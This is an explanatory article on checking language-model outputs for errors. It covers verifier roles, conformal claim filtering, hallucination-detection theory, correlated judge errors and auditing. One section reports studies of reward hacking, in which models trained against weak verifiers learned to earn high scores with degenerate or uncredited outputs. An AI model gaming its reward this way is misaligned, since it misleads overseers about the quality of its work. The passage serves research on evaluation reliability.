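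Selecting by stakes means asking what an undetected error would cost. If p is the probability that an answer is wrong, r the chance that the check catches the error, L the loss that this would prevent and k the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

p · r · L > k,

ignoring the cost of false alarms. Take a medical answer with a 2% chance of an error that would cost $1,000, and a quiz answer with a 20% chance of one that would cost $10. With r at 0.8, checking the medical answer prevents an expected loss of $16 and checking the quiz answer prevents $1.60. The medical answer should come first even though it is ten times less likely to be wrong.

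This rule needs calibrated probabilities, because comparing the medical answer with the quiz answer requires that a predicted 2% correspond to about 2 in 100 cases. A threshold on a confidence score, by contrast, works if the score ranks answers correctly, and Dong and colleagues found that converting scores to better-calibrated probabilities changed none of their retrieval decisions.

### Concept Fields

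The methods so far either measure an answer's form or compare its claims with evidence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) propose a method that falls between the two. It measures how one sentence leads to the next and compares this with how similar sentences continue in a trusted collection of texts. It uses a source, so it isn't strictly a structural signal, but it doesn't check whether a passage supports a claim.

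To prepare the collection, a program converts each sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers and stores the step to the next one, which is the next sentence's embedding minus its own. To score a new pair of sentences, it finds up to ten stored sentences close to the first one and averages their steps, giving closer sentences more weight. If Dᵢ is component i of the new pair's step, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of that component in the stored steps, the score is

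ζ = (1/k) · Σ |Dᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ,

where the sum covers the k = 50 components in which D and μ differ most. With only two components, a step of (0.3, 0.1), a mean of (0.1, 0.2) and standard deviations of 0.1, the score is (2 + 1)/2, or 1.5.

An answer counts as grounded if its score is below a lower threshold, ungrounded if its score is above an upper threshold, and "unsure" if its score is between the two. Widening the gap between the thresholds reduces mistakes among the decided answers but leaves more answers unsure. A user could send the unsure answers to a full source check.

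A high score means that texts in the collection usually continue differently, not that the sentence is false. One US federal regulation mentions homes along a lake shore and then says that Utah Lake is popular with boaters. A light rewording of the second sentence scored 1.65. A replacement, "Do not attempt to enter the residences", scored 6.44, although it contradicts nothing in the original. The researchers use high scores on fiction as a sign of originality.

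The main comparison used about 32,000 sentence pairs from the US Code of Federal Regulations. In each pair, a language model either reworded the second sentence slightly or changed its meaning. The F1 scores in the table cover only the cases that each method decided, with thresholds chosen to leave about half the cases undecided.

| Method | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Field | 0.984 | 0.978 |
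| Step from the nearest stored sentence, straight-line distance | 0.986 | 0.980 |
| Step from the nearest stored sentence, cosine distance | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Ordinary retrieval of the nearest sentence pair | 0.919 | 0.857 |

Comparing steps worked better than ordinary retrieval, but averaging ten steps was no better than using the nearest one. Kersting and colleagues argue that the Concept Field's advantage is that similar thresholds work for both regulations and fiction, while the other methods need new ones. The test was also easy, because the original pairs were in the collection and some alterations were obvious, such as a fee rule rewritten to mention "mysterious, almost mythical circumstances".

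In a more realistic test, a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, answered questions about the 2016 regulations without seeing them, and a larger model labelled the answers. The Concept Field's F1 was 0.84 on the half of the answers it decided, and ordinary retrieval reached about 0.86. Flagging every answer would have given a higher F1, 0.93, because 714 of the 829 answers were wrong.

On 160 of these answers that people had labelled, the Concept Field's AUROC was 0.559, and its confidence interval, 0.440 to 0.672, included chance. Ordinary retrieval reached 0.685. In the worked example, a score with an AUROC of 0.559 would select about 26 bad answers, compared with 21 for random selection. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached an F1 of 0.993 but left 16% of cases undecided. It was given the relevant regulation, whereas the other two methods had to search for a match.

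The researchers point out that a question followed by its answer is unlike the sentence pairs in the regulations, which could explain part of the drop. The embeddings may be another cause. A sentence saying funding "may be available" was closer to its negation (cosine similarity 0.98) than to a version saying funding "may very well be available" (0.96). When the researchers added slight random noise to another sentence's embedding and converted it back to text, a cost range of $7.7 to $87 million became $7.7 to $8.7 million.

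## What a verifier can do as a safeguard

A verifier is any component that scores or labels a model's output before someone relies on it. The same signal can be good enough for some jobs and unsafe for others, because some mistakes do more harm. A loop detector that wrongly stops one answer in a hundred wastes some computation, but a tool that wrongly certifies one medical answer in a hundred could injure someone. The table lists six roles in order of the trust they require.

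| Role | Evidence needed | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Signals that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a broken generation | The text repeats without progress | Wasted computation | A good answer cut short | Loop detectors |
| Request a further check | The signal finds errors more often than random selection | An error goes unchecked | One unnecessary check | Any score that passes this test on similar answers |
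| Mark doubtful claims | A fair share of the marks are right | The reader trusts an unmarked error | Wasted time, and readers who learn to ignore marks | Retrieval checks, and agreement scores for single claims |
| Choose among drafts | True drafts outrank false ones for the same question | The user gets a false draft | A better draft is lost | Retrieval checks, and scores tested on rival drafts |
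| Withhold an answer | A measured error rate at the chosen threshold | A wrong answer reaches the user | The user loses a right answer | Scores calibrated on labelled answers from the same use |
| Certify an answer | Support for every claim | An error carries an endorsement | A right answer stays uncertified | Checked proofs and calculations, or sources that a person has read |

### Stopping, referring and marking

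To stop a loop, a program only has to establish that more text would add nothing. The rule can be strict, since a loop it misses will end at the length limit. But the text before the loop may still contain errors. For example, Gemma 4 E2B had already skipped dozens of constellations when it began repeating "Volans".

Weak scores can help choose which answers to check further, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether an answer is correct. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests detectors on questions about scientists that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, including many where the model could state the relevant facts separately. Detectors that used hidden states or repeated answers had AUROCs of about 0.57 to 0.73. A method with access to the scientists' full profiles reached 0.987. The comparison is unequal because the profiles contained the answers, but it indicates how much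 a detector gains from the right source.

Marking claims for a reader requires a score for each claim, which rules out most structural signals. Marking also gets harder as models improve, because when fewer claims are false, a larger share of the marks are wrong. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, it makes 45 correct marks and about 48 wrong ones. If only 10 are false, it makes 9 correct marks and about 50 wrong ones. Showing the retrieved passage beside each mark helps the reader dismiss wrong marks quickly.

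### Choosing among drafts

A verifier that chooses among drafts only has to rank answers to the same question, which is usually easier than judging one answer alone. But all the drafts may be wrong, and picking the one with the best score favours errors that the verifier can't detect. Suppose a verifier passes 10% of false drafts, independently of one another. If a model writes ten drafts and all are false, the chance that at least one passes is

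1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Training a model to score well with a verifier takes this selection much further. In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score is the reward, so the model becomes more likely to write whatever scores highly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained on medical and scientific questions, with a verifier that checked each response against a list of criteria. Judgments from a separate panel served as the reference.

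When GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, the reward it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed 92% of the time, and its reward stayed close to the panel's during training. Even so, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that GPT-OSS-120B newly credited during training. Agreement measured before training therefore doesn't show how reliable a verifier will be once a model has learned from the verifier's mistakes.

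*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that the reward from a small verifier of mathematical answers diverged from GPT-4o's judgement after about 450 training steps. Most of the outputs that exploited the verifier were single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. A simple structural check might catch these, but it wouldn't catch a fluent false answer that the verifier accepts.

### Withholding answers

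A system that withholds suspicious answers gives up some coverage, the share of answers it shows, to lower the error rate among the answers it does show. Sorting the answers by suspicion score and calculating both figures at every threshold gives the curve that relates them. The table gives points on two such curves, one for a score with an AUROC of 0.60 and one for a score with an AUROC of 0.90, using an invented example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

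| Coverage | Wrong answers shown, AUROC 0.60 | Error rate | Wrong answers shown, AUROC 0.90 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 70 | 9% | 24 | 3% |
| 50% | 37 | 7% | 5 | 1% |
| 20% | 12 | 6% | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |

To cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, a system has to withhold about 10% of answers if it uses the strong score and about 94% if it uses the weak one. A weak score can therefore be useful for choosing which answers to check but nearly useless for deciding which to withhold.

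Where to stop on the curve depends on the stakes. If a right answer is worth B to the user and a wrong one costs L, showing an answer is worthwhile when its probability of being wrong is below

B / (B + L).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the verifier should block any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Its raw suspicion score isn't a probability, so applying this rule requires a set of answers labelled right or wrong to convert the score into one.

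### Removing claims to meet an error target

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to claims, so that a system can remove the doubtful parts of an answer and show the rest. It works as follows:

1. **Score the claims.** A language model splits each answer into claims. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score is the number of them that contain it.
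2. **Label a calibration set.** People judge every claim in n answers.
3. **Find each answer's safe threshold.** This is the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims when the system removes everything at or below it. It equals the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
4. **Choose one threshold for all answers.** Put the n safe thresholds in ascending order and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the target error rate.
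5. **Filter new answers.** Remove every claim that scores at or below the chosen threshold, and merge the rest into a text.

Suppose all five extra answers for the Payne-Gaposchkin biography mention hydrogen, four mention Wendover, two give 1903 as the birth year and one mentions walks in the Chilterns. The birth year is the highest-scoring false claim, so this answer's safe threshold is 2. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, the system uses the 90th threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

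The guarantee assumes that the new answer and the 99 calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is equally likely. The new answer's safe threshold is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration threshold, and in that case every claim the system keeps is true. The other 10% of answers may still contain a false claim. A stricter target needs more labels, and 99 answers can't guarantee an error rate below 1%.

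The guarantee holds for any score, even random numbers, but with a poor score the system removes many true claims along with the false ones. Counting how often a claim recurs has the same weakness as other checks based on sampling agreement, which is that a model can repeat a false claim across samples. If ten or more of the 99 calibration answers contain a false claim that all five samples repeat, the 90th threshold is the highest possible score, and the system removes every claim.

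Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, the system removed around half of the claims, which raised the share of answers without a false claim from roughly a quarter to about 80%. On Natural Questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

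The researchers split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The average result matched the target closely, but results from single splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of that spread comes from testing on only 25 answers, but a team that calibrates once on a small set could still end up well below its target.

### Tests of the guarantee

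The guarantee is an average over all prompts. For example, if four-fifths of the prompts are about famous people, a system could meet a 90% target by being right on 95% of those prompts and 70% of the rest. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* shows that filtered answers are substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects are probably underrepresented.

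An empty answer also counts as a success, because it contains no false claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, 2026) therefore also measured accuracy among the answers that kept at least one claim. If 90 of 100 outputs count as factual but 40 are empty, only 50 of the other 60, or 83%, are factual. They found that filtering to meet strict factuality targets often left little or nothing useful.

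They also tested what happens when new answers differ from the calibration set. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered the output of Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy but left many more outputs empty.

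In one study, a small entailment model that compared each claim in a biography with the source document did as well as much larger language models that rated the claims, and it used less than a hundredth of the computation. The system already had a suitable source in these tests, so the result doesn't cover retrieval failures.

Even a change of settings can break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied the temperature and quantization (how precisely the model's numbers are stored). They used multiple-choice questions, for which the conformal method returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. On one benchmark with eight small models, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time on average when the settings were the same in calibration and use. When the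 settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst result was 50.8%.

The failures occurred mostly at low temperatures, probably because lowering the temperature pushes the probability of a correct but second-ranked option below a cut-off set at a higher temperature. The effect was mild or even reversed for some models and datasets. Calibrating under every likely setting and using the most cautious threshold restores the guarantee but keeps more wrong options. The same approach to filtering claims would remove more true ones.

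Removing claims one at a time can also damage an argument. If a proof loses its third step, the fourth may no longer follow. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead favours whole answers whose claims score well together, and lets the system abstain. The paper reports more useful output than with filtering, especially where claims depend on one another.

### Certifying correctness and the limits of detection

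Certifying an answer means telling readers they can stop checking it. Conformal filtering can't justify this, because a 90% target allows one answer in ten to contain a false claim, and the filter doesn't identify which. A computer can certify a formal proof or a matrix product by checking every step. For ordinary prose, someone has to confirm that a reliable source supports each claim.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a detector could learn to recognise errors from true statements alone. They model each possible world as a "language", the set of statements true in it. The detector is given a countable list of candidate languages, but isn't told which one is K, the language of the real world. It receives true statements one by one, in any order, and every true statement eventually appears.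 It can also query which statements the model is able to produce. After each example, it outputs a guess about whether the model ever produces a statement outside K. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

They prove this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the real language from the same examples. A classical result by Dana Angluin shows that few collections of languages allow this.

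A small example, not from the paper, shows the difficulty. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model can produce every statement. An adversary gives the detector only true statements, starting with statement 1 repeated over and over. If only statement 1 is true, the model makes errors, so the detector must eventually report errors. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector reports errors again, then adds statement 3, and so on forever. The full sequence includes every statement, so all of them are true and the model makes no errors, yet the detector reports errors infinitely often.

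(The paper's own illustration, where each language is the set of multiples of one number, doesn't have this difficulty. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually identifies the language. The theorem doesn't depend on the illustration.)

Labelled errors remove the obstacle. If the detector receives every statement marked true or false, it can flag the model as soon as it reaches a false statement that the model can produce. It will eventually reach one if any exists, and it will never flag a model that makes no errors. This works for every countable collection.

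The theorem doesn't rule out detecting errors in practice. It concerns whether a model ever errs, not whether a particular answer is false, and it requires the detector to become right permanently. A detector that catches 90% of errors would fail this standard and still be useful. The positive result doesn't establish how many labels are enough, and the detector can't determine when its guesses have become reliable. Still, the result is a reason to collect labelled errors as well as good answers.

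### Checkers that share the writer's errors

A model that checks its own answer may fail because it lacks the relevant fact or because it doesn't use what it has learned. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by giving 14 open models the same error in two ways. Either the error appeared in the model's own answer or the user appeared to have made it. The models were not reasoning models, and some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui calculated a "blind spot":

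1 − (accuracy after the model's own error / accuracy after the user's error).

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own, its blind spot is 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, but this was tested only on wrong answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

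Tsui inserted those errors, however. When models saw their own natural mistakes presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Using another model helps if it makes different mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by the model that apparently wrote the pieces and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the first model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight model from another developer did no better than the original model. The study has a single author, who excluded one set of reviews because its origin was uncertain.

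The same doubt applies to *PROVE* (2026), which concerns questions about medical images. Its verifier had an AUROC of 0.821 when a different model checked the answers and 0.726 when models checked their own. GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models reached about 0.65 on theirs. Much of the gain from using a different model may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors.

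Suppose a second model answers each question itself and accepts the first model's answer if the two match. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, it will accept 30% of the first model's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept 17%.

Adding more judges may help less than their number suggests. If the errors of n judges all have correlation ρ with one another, their average vote is about as informative as that of

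n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges count as 1.7. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a significant winner that disappeared once the test allowed for shared errors. Similarly, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of judge tend to be wrong on the same items, so passing doubtful cases from one to the other gains little.

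Commercial products already use chains of models. IO+'s *New platform pits Claude, Chat GPT, and Grok against each other* (2026) describes Vera, a Dutch service in which Claude writes an answer, GPT checks it, Grok looks for weak arguments and Perplexity searches the web. The article gives no test results. Perplexity is the only model it describes as looking for outside sources, so agreement among the other models is weaker evidence than readers might assume from the number of steps.

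### What readers do with a missing warning

Some readers already treat a model's agreement with itself as verification. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on detecting hallucinations mentioned checking. Of these, 70% described using other sources and 30% described questioning the same model again. The study didn't test whether students check less after a tool marks an answer as safe. Testing that would require showing randomly chosen readers the same answers with and without the mark and counting the errors they catch.

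Whether a weak tool helps can depend on how often readers still check the answers it doesn't flag. Suppose readers without a tool check 40% of answers and always spot an error when they check. They catch 40 of 100 errors. Now suppose a weak tool flags 31 of those errors and readers check everything it flags. If they still check 40% of the unflagged answers, they catch about 59 errors. If they check only 10%, they catch about 38. They catch fewer errors with the tool than without it when they check less than about 13% of unflagged answers.

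An interface should never display "no warning" as "verified". In the example with an AUROC of 0.60, 69 of the 789 unflagged answers are wrong, so the lack of a flag lowers the chance of an error only from 10% to 8.7%. A missing warning can also mean that no check ran or that the search found nothing. Accurate labels would be "not checked", "no evidence found", "contradicted by this passage" and "supported by this passage", the last two with a link to the passage and its date. A loop detector should display nothing when it finds no loop, because a green tick would suggest that it had checked the facts.

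### Auditing the answers that passed

People usually look at the answers a verifier flags, which reveals its false alarms but not its misses. To find the misses, someone has to draw a random sample of the answers that passed and check them against sources, without seeing the verifier's scores.

Suppose a verifier passes 10,000 answers in a month and flags another 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 400 of the flagged answers are wrong. An auditor checks 300 of the passed answers and finds that six, or 2%, are wrong. At that rate, about 200 of the passed answers are wrong, so the verifier caught 400 of about 600 errors, a recall of 67%. Because the audit sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate among passed answers is wide, from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which gives a recall between 48% and 85%.

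The month's answers can contain errors even if the sample has none. If n randomly chosen answers are all correct, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. A sample of 300 with no errors is therefore consistent with a 1% error rate, or 100 wrong answers among the month's 10,000. The auditor can sample higher-stakes subjects more heavily and then weight the results by each subject's share of the month's answers.

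The auditor should have people do the checking and, where possible, use sources that the verifier didn't consult. A second language model could make the same errors as the verifier, and a mistake in a shared source would go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend using true answers to calibrate the measured error rate for each pair of model and judge.

The audit has to be repeated whenever the model, its settings, the source collection or the kind of question changes. Its labelled errors can help reset a conformal threshold, but the new calibration set must be a random sample of all answers. Using only answers that the verifier passed would make the model look more accurate than it is and set the threshold too low.
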